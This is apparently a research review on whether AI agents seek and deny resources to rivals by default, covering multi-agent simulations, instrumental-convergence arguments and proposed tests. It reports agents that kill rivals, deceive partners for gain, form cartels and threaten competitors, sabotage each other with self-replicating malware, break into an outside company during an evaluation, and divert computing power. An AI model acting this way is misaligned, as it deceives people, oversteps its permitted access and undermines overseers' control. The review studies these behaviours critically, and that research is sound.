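Payoffs cannot explain these attacks. An agent that stands still survives about 20 steps, and one that kills its neighbour at the start survives about 40 before it dies too, but the rules attach no value to the extra steps. The large differences between models under the same prompt suggest that their priors influence the attacks, and the effect of one added sentence on GPT-4o suggests that framing does too.

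The agents were also told in their prompt that they could "attack and kill other agents" to get their energy, whereas the agents in Gathering had to discover what their beam was useful for. At every step, they had to report their "thoughts and feelings", which may encourage a model to play a character in danger. Masumori and Ikegami saw similar behaviour with milder wording, such as "attack" alone, but these versions still included attacking as an option.

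Masumori and Ikegami do not state how many trials they ran, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the reported spreads exactly fit six trials per condition. GPT-4o therefore attacked in five of six trials with the standard prompt and in one of six with the extra sentence. If the sentence had no effect, a gap at least this wide would still occur about 8% of the time.

The two-agent test also does not establish that scarcity caused the attacks, because it had no version with plentiful energy. In a larger simulation with up to 60 agents and renewable energy, GPT-4o shared often but still attacked occasionally. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) is better designed to test the effect of scarcity because it gives agents the same choices under scarce, moderate and abundant resources, but its harmful option hurts humans rather than rival agents.

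Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as a survival instinct that models absorb from human writing, but another of their tests makes a single instinct unlikely. They told agents to fetch treasure across a strip of lethal poison. Gemini-2.5-Pro, which had killed its neighbour in half of the trials, crossed the poison every time. Claude-3.5-Haiku never attacked anyone, yet it went for the treasure in only a third of trials. The models that killed were therefore not consistently the ones that avoided death. The results also contradict the claim that larger models are more aggressive, because GPT-4.1 and Claude-Sonnet-4 never attacked and the lighter Gemini-2.5-Flash did.

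An earlier simulation, *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), raises the same problem of behaviour possibly copied from training text. Under scarcity, its agents mostly robbed and resisted one another until some agreed to obey others, and they ended up under a single ruler. The paper compares this with the political theory of Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people accept a ruler to escape such conflict. A model whose training text includes Hobbes could reproduce that sequence from the text, whatever the payoffs. The paper claims only that the pattern has a Hobbesian structure.

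### Overdrawing a shared supply

Other simulations give agents a renewable resource and no means of attack. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces the best known, GovSim, which has scenarios about a fishery, a pasture and a polluted river. In the fishery, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains at the end of a month doubles, up to that limit. Five agents can therefore each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. They choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and then talk. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers.

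Most of the models, all from 2024 or earlier, never sustained the resource for the full twelve months. GPT-4o did best, sustaining it in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude-3 Opus with 46.7%. The weakest models emptied the supply in the first month, leaving each agent with 20 tons instead of the 120 it could have had over the year with restraint.

Piatti and colleagues wrote the instructions to avoid nudging agents towards greed or cooperation, and they attribute the collapses mostly to poor reasoning about long-term effects. Asking agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did made the resource last significantly longer. Letting agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. The researchers also tested deliberate greed by adding a newcomer to a group of GPT-4o agents and telling it to maximise its own profit without regard to the others. The survival rate fell to 33.3%, and the equality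 score dropped from 94.4 to 71.7.

A language model can overuse a shared resource even when it has correctly calculated the sustainable share. In sample reasoning that *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) prints from a similar game, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3 all worked out that each player could safely take $15. GPT-4o and o3 took that amount, but GPT-4o-mini took $18, reasoning that others might take less. These are single examples, so they do not show how often this happens.

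Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, tested newer models and added a control that GovSim lacked, an abundant version of the same world. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 managed households that generate electricity by day and need it at night. Each agent could store energy, reduce its demand, contribute to a shared reserve, or draw on it. The researchers told each agent to keep its own supply running. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken.

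The reserve refills fastest at an intermediate level, so there is a maximum rate at which it can replace what the agents draw. The researchers changed only how quickly it refilled. All three families preserved the reserve when the agents' combined demand was at or below the maximum rate, and ran it down when demand was 10% or 20% above it. At 20%, the reserve fell below its most productive level within five to seven rounds. The agents' requests in the early rounds averaged 1.21 times the maximum refill rate, about their full demand, so on average they seem to have cut back very little.

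This comparison shows that scarcity triggered the overuse, but a second shows that the payoffs alone do not explain it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that four perfectly self-interested planners with a discount factor of 0.95 would keep the reserve going. The language models behaved like planners who care much less about the future. The cause is therefore the instruction to protect one's own supply, the models' priors, or both. Models from three companies responded alike, so the explanation is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's models.

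*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes "competitive resource overreach", in which many agents each ask for a reasonable amount but together exceed the limit, from monopolisation, in which a few agents capture most of the supply. Overreach can easily occur in GovSim and the energy reserve, but neither gives agents an action for excluding a rival. An agent that overfishes leaves less for others, as in the commons game, but only as a side effect of feeding itself.

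Scarcity also had mixed effects where agents could do more than harvest. In *The Energy Society* (2026), five agents earn energy by doing jobs and spend it on deciding what to do. When the jobs on offer fell from 12 to 6 per round, two agents took on more of the hard jobs and completed them more successfully, perhaps because a shorter list made the good jobs easier to spot.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) studied messages between trading agents. When an agent's stock was in the lowest quarter for its run, the odds that it sent a message judged misaligned were 1.58 times as high. If the usual rate were 5%, that would raise it to about 7.7%. With a stricter panel of judges, the ratio fell to 1.10, with an uncertainty range of 0.71 to 1.70, so there may be no effect. It is also unclear from the paper whether agents misstated facts to obtain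 goods, which would count as competing for resources, or skipped checking facts under pressure, which would not.

### Whether more capable models compete harder

Two papers from 2026 report that more advanced agents do worse at sharing a limited resource. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) uses a game named after a bar that is pleasant only when uncrowded. In each round, every agent decides whether to request one unit of a resource. If requests stay within capacity, agents that asked gain a point and agents that held back lose one. If requests exceed capacity, the scores reverse. The agents know the rules, the number of players and the capacity, but they cannot talk to each other.

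When four agents shared a system with capacity for two, small models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds. Large models such as GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded it in 72.5%. Agents that tossed a coin would have overloaded it in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson suggest that capable models reason alike and so make the same choice at the same time.

Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in other ways, including the agents' assigned personalities, which had a larger effect than model size. In games with three large-model agents and room for one, a group told to be cautious overloaded the system 25% of the time, and a group told to be optimistic 89% of the time. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. They put 19 of the 20 agents from their four-player large-model runs in a group that took part in overloads in about 21% of rounds on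 average. But an overload needs at least three of the four agents, so at an overload rate of 72.5% the average agent must take part in at least 54% of rounds. Unless the two figures come from different runs, one of them is wrong.

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) describes a similar game with seven agents, in which sophistication made overloads more frequent when capacity was below about half the number of agents, and less frequent above that. Sophistication here meant mixing different models, adjusting a number that controlled how far each agent trusted its prediction, and adding a hand-written rule for forming groups, rather than using more capable models. The models were all tiny, with 124 to 410 million parameters, and each one only predicted the next number in a list of past demand. The simplest version, which did best under scarcity,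 requested access at random with a probability that the researchers had already matched to the capacity, while the other versions were not given the capacity.

Johnson also reports that some agents did well under extreme scarcity. With room for only one agent, one type won 84.2% of the time even though the system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. Under these scoring rules, only agents that hold back win an overloaded round, so this type won at least three quarters of all rounds by staying away from the resource rather than seizing it.

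Neither paper shows that capability makes agents compete harder for resources, and GovSim suggests the opposite, since larger models preserved the supply better. The two games reward different skills. In GovSim, all five agents can calculate the correct amount to take and then take it. In the bar game, agents that reason identically are bound to fail, because some have to go and others have to stay home.

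### Training language models on their own reward

Most of these studies leave open what happens when language models learn by playing the game, as the agents in Gathering did. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by reinforcement learning, rewarding each agent for its own score.

In one game, two agents divide ten coins in each round. Each agent sees only its own hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands determine which agent values a coin at 10 points and which at 1 point. The agents exchange messages, and then both state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, each gets a share in proportion to its request.

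In a single round, asking for all ten coins is always the best choice. If both agents do so, each gets five coins, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If they give every coin to the agent that values it more, the average is 50, and over many rounds each agent is in that position about equally often. The trained agents told each other their hands honestly, then asked for all ten coins and averaged 27.5.

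In a control run, the same model reached 49.9 when trained in the same game on the sum of both agents' scores. The wording and the model stayed the same, so the payoffs made the difference. The models' prior human norms delayed the greedy result but did not prevent it. In a disguised version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the models began by cooperating more than greedy players would, and training gradually removed this extra cooperation.

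Agents trained on the summed reward were easy to exploit. Paired with greedy agents, they scored 17.5 while their partners scored 50.6. A greedy agent trained against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model, learned to claim falsely that scissors beat rock so that its partner would ask for fewer coins. GPT-OSS-120B, running with little time to reason, accepted the claim. Taking coins by deception is closer to resource denial than overfishing is, and it arose from a reward that covered only the agent's own coins.

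As a remedy, Piche and colleagues propose Advantage Alignment, which adjusts training so that each agent takes account of how its actions affect its partner's rewards. Their agents cooperated with cooperators, punished greedy partners, and scored 41.6 when paired with copies of themselves. Every run without the added term produced greedy agents, as did two of the eight runs with it. The method failed altogether when the researchers applied it to a different model, Olmo 3, without retuning.

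Selection among strategies can have the same effect as training. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis and Leibo (2026) had models write selfish and collective strategies in words and then turn them into code. Agents then copied whichever strategies scored well in three games, one of them a common-pool resource game. In larger groups, the selfish strategies took over and everyone did badly.

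Training can also alter a model's prior. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents compete in business. Anthropic's Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in the test. Anthropic traced this to training for business tasks and to training that taught Claude to resist hostile agents. When it left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. The test still rewarded competition, so the payoffs alone were not enough to produce the misconduct.

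### Programs that contain attack rules

Gallego's March 2026 study, mentioned earlier for its version of Gathering, also covered Cleanup. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the programs and revised each one three times. In one condition the model received only the average reward, and in the other it also received measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. In both conditions the model was instructed to maximise reward per agent.

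Attack rules did appear in the sample Gathering program from the reward-only condition. It fires whenever one more hit would remove a rival directly ahead, and it turns to line up such a shot. It chases wounded rivals within eight squares, starts fights with any that come within two, and runs away when it is one hit from removal itself. The sample program from the other condition never fires and assigns each apple to the agent with the shortest path to it.

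These rules more likely came from the prompt than from the payoffs, since the programs could only shoot copies of themselves. The prompt describes a beam that removes "rivals" and lists functions for finding opponents and aiming at them, including one named "exploitative action", though its example program never shoots. In the condition with more feedback, the model was also told that "peace" meant an absence of aggressive shooting, which is a hint against attacking. Both conditions used the same prompt for the first draft, so counting the attack rules in first drafts and in later revisions would separate the effect of the prompt from that of the feedback.

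The study gives no such counts, and its main results omit the peace score, so it is unclear how common the attack rules were. The rules cannot have reduced the total harvest much. In Gathering, Claude's programs collected 3.47 apples per step with reward-only feedback and 3.53 with the additional measures. Gemini's collected 4.58 and 4.59, close to the maximum of about 4.8 that the regrowth timer allows.

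In Cleanup, the sample programs assign agents to cleaning in different ways, and neither excerpt contains rules for attacking. Gallego obtained clear cases of denial only by asking for them. When prompted to find ways of cheating, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program that set its rivals' removal timers so high that they never returned, which raised one agent's reward from 17 to 103.

### Agents with conflicting instructions

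In most of these games, every agent has the same goal, but Anderson describes an Anthropic experiment in which the goals differed. Several Claude agents worked in a shared codebase, each with instructions to convert it to a different programming language. Although none had instructions to attack, the agents tried to stop and shut down one another, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware.

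This is the clearest case of denial by language-model agents in the studies considered here, because the agents disabled rivals to keep control of something they all needed. It is weaker evidence that agents with unrelated goals come into conflict, since a codebase cannot be entirely in two languages, so one agent's success ruled out another's. Giving the agents compatible tasks in the same codebase would show how much of the sabotage depended on their goals being incompatible.

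### Incidents outside simulations

Two incidents from real systems sometimes come up in the same discussions, though neither involved agents denying resources to rivals. In July 2026, groups of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anderson says they wanted the evaluation's answers, but METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. In the other incident, an agent that an Alibaba team was training reportedly diverted computing power.

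## What the cases have been taken to prove, and how to test it

### Who cites the experiments

Several works on the dangers of advanced AI cite hide-and-seek as early evidence that agents seek resources by default. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes the hide-and-seek agents as rudimentary systems "discovering" that acquiring resources is useful. Carlsmith expects a sophisticated planner to do the same in the real world, where money, energy and computing power help with a very wide variety of objectives.

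Carlsmith cautions that the arena was simple and that it is unclear how much the agents planned. He adds that OpenAI was not trying to discourage control of objects and seems to have built the arena to see whether tool use would emerge. He also thinks the motive for locking ramps, keeping them from an opponent, could matter between humans and AI systems.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also treats the agents' tool use as an instrumental goal learned without direct reward. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines power-seeking as a tendency to preserve options and acquire resources whatever the goal, and gives hide-and-seek as an example. But those agents had only the goals of hiding and finding, so the example cannot show what agents with other goals would do. The behaviour it describes, building barriers and climbing over them, also mostly involves using resources rather than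 denying them to others.

Two other prominent works make their case without hide-and-seek or Gathering. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) relies on the theorems about power and on studies of language models. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), Hadshar judged the conceptual case for power-seeking strong but the empirical evidence weak, and knew of no convincing example in a real-world system. The review names one toy demonstration, the Off-Switch Game, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes as a theoretical model.

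Hadshar also interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk from AI, none of them sceptics. Several said that empirical results were only a small part of their reasons for concern. Another guessed that their concern rested 60% on conceptual argument and 40% on examples, but admitted to "pulling this out of the air". For these researchers, most of the case would remain even if hide-and-seek were shown to prove little.

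Hadshar wrote in 2023 that one plausible explanation for the weak evidence is that current systems may not be capable or goal-directed enough to seek power. *Institutional AI*, from 2026, cites a review with the same findings, apparently Hadshar's, but makes the stronger claim that the lack of clear examples is *likely* due to unsophisticated systems and not to a fault in the theory.

### A prize for an example

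A participant in an online forum discussion offered $100 for an example of instrumental convergence that was surprising, natural and reproducible. The example had to come from an AI trained on an unrelated task, and it could not be built to win the prize.

Another participant suggested hide-and-seek, citing the agents' exploitation of a flaw in the physics simulation. The participant conceded that this might not be general enough to count and that the researchers had been looking for new behaviour. The person offering the prize replied that unexpected behaviour alone was not enough. Neither discussed how agents lock ramps, which is much closer to resource denial.

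A third participant objected that examples were everywhere, since any agent trained to play a game with resources or a currency learns to collect them, including AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II. On this view, resource acquisition is a standard case of convergence, and an example need not be surprising. The person offering the prize wanted a narrower kind of example, in which a task has a modest correct solution and the AI overshoots it. An AI that was asked to duplicate a strawberry and took over the world to do it would count, but one that conquered the world in the strategy game Civilization would not, because conquest is an intended way to win.

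Someone else guessed that two StarCraft agents rewarded only for gathering would fight for control of the map, but found no example in an hour of searching. A small version of this had already appeared in 2017, in the game Gathering.

The winning entry was a chess engine. About eight years earlier, its author had modified Stockfish to value moving its king up the board. When the engine looked only a few moves ahead, it advanced the king at once, but when it looked further ahead, it mostly attacked the opponent first to make the advance safe, and moved the king late in the game.

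This is a better example than hide-and-seek in one respect, because the programmed goal was not to harm the opponent. But the engine still gave checkmate an infinite value, so it may have attacked in order to win. Another participant suggested removing that value, and the author agreed that this was the right next step. The entry also relies on old memories and one published sample game.

### Four meanings of convergence

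The participants disagreed partly because they used one word for different claims, and so do the published works.

| What "convergence" means | Who uses it this way | Does hide-and-seek show it? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent learns to control something useful that its reward does not mention | The participant who cited strategy games | Yes |
| Agents with widely different goals adopt similar strategies | Bostrom, Arbital | No, because the agents had only two goals, each the reverse of the other |
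| An agent with a limited goal takes far more than it needs | The person who offered the prize | No, because locking the spare boxes helped the hiders to win |
| A planning system with faulty objectives seeks power that its designers did not intend | Carlsmith | No, because the objective was the intended one and the amount of planning is unclear |

Almost any successfully trained agent meets the weakest of these definitions, since walking towards an apple would count. An example that meets only this definition doesn't support a claim about many goals or about unintended power. Carlsmith calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim, so the stronger versions need their own evidence.

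"Default" is also ambiguous. Tarsney separates two claims behind the worry about advanced AI. The first is that agents tend to have goals that people do not want them to have. The second is that developers will find it hard to ensure, before deployment, that they have removed all such tendencies. Changing the reward ended competition in several of the experiments described earlier, which bears on the second claim but not on the first, because a tendency can be a default and still be easy to remove.

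Agents that converge on the same resources also don't necessarily fight over them. The forum post *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* argues that a sensible agent pursues an instrumental goal without making a wide range of other instrumental goals harder to achieve. In its restaurant example, many tasks need clean plates and empty counter space, so a cook baking a cake has reason to keep both available. This is persuasive when the tasks belong to a shared project, but it doesn't apply to hiders and seekers, because one team's success is the other's failure.

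### Why another case of denial settles little

Both explanations predict denial where it pays, as noted earlier, so one more case barely changes the odds between them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, shows how many cases it would take. Let *C* stand for default convergence, *S* for the environment-specific explanation and *E* for an observation:

$$\frac{P(C\mid E)}{P(S\mid E)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid S)}$$

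The last fraction measures how strongly the observation favours convergence. If it were 1.05 for each case of denial in a world that rewards denial, moving from even odds to ten to one would take nearly fifty independent cases. A single experiment with a fraction of 10 would be enough. Many of the published cases share authors, code or designs, so they are not independent.

The cases count heavily against the view that trial-and-error learners would never discover indirect ways to hold rivals back. If denial in Gathering had a probability of 0.1 under that view and 0.9 under each of the other two views, one such result would shift the odds against it by a factor of nine. Risk arguments depend on the premise that these learners can discover such methods, and the experiments support it well.

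Missing examples are no more decisive. Someone who believes in convergence can say, as Hadshar's interviewees do, that the systems were not yet goal-directed enough. A sceptic can say that denial gave the systems no advantage in the settings where companies used them. Both replies are reasonable, but someone who counts the toy cases as confirmation and excuses every absence holds a theory that no result can contradict. To avoid this, defenders of convergence need to say in advance how capable an agent must be before they expect denial.

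### Five tests on which the explanations differ

Denial could be a default in two ways. It might be advantageous for most goals in most environments, or agents might acquire a tendency towards it that persists when conditions differ from those in training. Two of the tests, training under many rewards and penalizing denial, mainly address the first possibility. The other three mainly address the second, and in those the researchers should at first keep the trained networks frozen.

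| Test | Result that favours default convergence | Result that favours the environment-specific explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Train under many unrelated rewards | Denial appears for most rewards, including those that never mention the resource | Denial appears only when the reward depends directly on the resource |
| Remove the rival | The agent still takes and guards more than it uses | Guarding and locking stop |
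| Restore abundance | The agent keeps excluding others | Exclusion stops soon after supplies recover |
| Move the agent to a new world | It finds new means of denial sooner than an untrained agent | It has no head start |
| Charge a cost for denial | Agents switch to another method, or stop only at a high price | A small charge ends denial for most goals |

#### Many unrelated rewards

Researchers could build a world with a limited stock of fuel and give each agent a randomly drawn task, such as stacking blocks, lighting rooms or reaching a place. Fuel would help with many of the tasks, but few would reward collecting it directly. The researchers would train a new pair of agents for each draw, then repeat the training with one agent alone to see how much fuel it takes. If agents denied fuel to each other in 60 of 100 draws, the true rate of denial across such tasks would probably lie between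 50% and 70%.

A sceptic could object that such a figure describes one world and one list of tasks, both chosen by the researchers. Publishing the list before training and repeating the experiment in several worlds would weaken this objection but not remove it. If denial were rare, a defender of convergence could fairly say that the agents were too weak to discover it, since hide-and-seek agents took a long time to learn ramp defence. The experiment should therefore include some agents rewarded directly for fuel. If they never learn denial either, a low figure for the other agents would not be evidence against convergence.

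Training one agent on all the tasks would instead test whether acquiring resources can become a goal in itself. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that this could happen because many real tasks require resources, so training could repeatedly reinforce acquiring them. Broader training removes many accidental links between reward and features of the environment, but the link between reward and resources might survive because it holds in so many tasks. An agent that had learned the goal should collect fuel even in a new task where fuel is useless. This result would support a real default toward acquiring resources, though one produced by the mixture of tasks and not by the agent's reasoning.

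#### Removing the rival

The simplest version, suggested earlier, is to count what trained hiders lock when there are no seekers. Hiders would then score on every step whatever they did, so locking would not reduce their reward. If they kept locking, it might be a leftover habit that nothing had corrected. Researchers could add a small penalty for each lock and continue training to see how quickly the habit disappears.

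If the locking stopped at once, that wouldn't refute Bostrom's version of convergence, because an agent that reasons about its situation has no need to lock out a rival that doesn't exist. But his version predicts that the agent will keep acquiring whatever helps with its goal, so the researchers should record how much the agent takes as well as how much it locks. They should also make the rival's absence visible to the agent, since an agent that has usually met seekers may sensibly prepare for them.

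#### Restoring abundance

In the commons game, agents stopped tagging while apples were plentiful, but they were still learning under those conditions. A more informative test would be to place agents that have already learned to fight under scarcity among plentiful apples. If they learned to fight in response to scarcity, they should fire less as soon as they see the apples.

Defenders of instrumental convergence reasonably object to tests that use apples. An agent can pick only so many, so a surplus has no use, whereas more energy or computing power might keep helping with a goal that has no natural limit. A fairer test would use a resource that keeps raising the chance of success by smaller and smaller amounts, as each extra check does for the paperclip maker. The reward should still depend only on success, because rewarding agents for holding the resource would directly encourage hoarding.

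If the agents kept shooting, it could be because they had trained only on sparse maps and responded to the new one as if it were sparse too. If they then stopped after a little training with abundant resources, that would support this explanation.

#### Moving to a new world

The nearest existing result is the keys-and-chests experiment, whose agents kept collecting keys they did not need. This looks like hoarding, and *Institutional AI* presents it as confusion about an instrumental goal.

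Hadshar raises two difficulties with evidence of this kind. The differences between training and test were sometimes very crude. For example, an agent trained with cheese always in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner even after the cheese was moved. Researchers also can't tell from behaviour alone which goal, if any, the network learned. An agent that goes for keys may value them, or it may simply move towards anything that looks like a key.

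Testing the agents in several new worlds would help to separate these possibilities. Researchers could move agents that learned to tag rivals over apples to a world with wells and doors they can shut. If the agents learned a tendency to exclude rivals, rather than a habit of firing the beam, they should discover the doors sooner than new agents do. A defender of convergence can blame a failure on weak learners, and a sceptic can attribute a success to the new worlds being too similar to the old one. Both objections are easier to assess if researchers also train agents in the first world without rivals, since those agents would have the same general skills.

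#### Charging a cost

In the worked example for Gathering, a tag brought a net gain of four apples when supply was moderately scarce, so a penalty of more than four apples per tag should end the shooting. If agents kept shooting after much more training, they would have acquired something like a drive. Stopping would fit both explanations, because calculating agents should stop under either one.

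It would be more useful to measure how large a penalty is needed to deter agents from using the beam, across many goals and worlds. Researchers could also leave another method unpenalised, for example by penalising use of the beam but not the blocking of a doorway. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that penalties for observed power-seeking could teach a system to seek power more discreetly. It also discusses the nearest unblocked strategy problem, in which a system that strongly pursues a goal exploits small loopholes in its constraints. If agents switched from the beam to the doorway in most worlds, the incentive to exclude rivals would be robust and wouldn't depend on the beam. A sceptic could still object that the designers left the doorway open. The best reply is that, outside a simulation, nobody can penalise every method of excluding rivals.

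Carlsmith describes a middle possibility, in which training might teach a system not to consider plans that involve seeking power, even where they would help. The example is an electricity-grid controller that wrongly favours one town but never considers seeking power to serve it. Carlsmith suspects that such selective blindness would be hard to produce. Researchers could test for it by removing the charge after training and watching whether denial returns. If denial stayed absent through long further training, while agents trained without the charge learned it readily, the charge would have produced a lasting restraint and not just a temporary change in which actions were rewarded.
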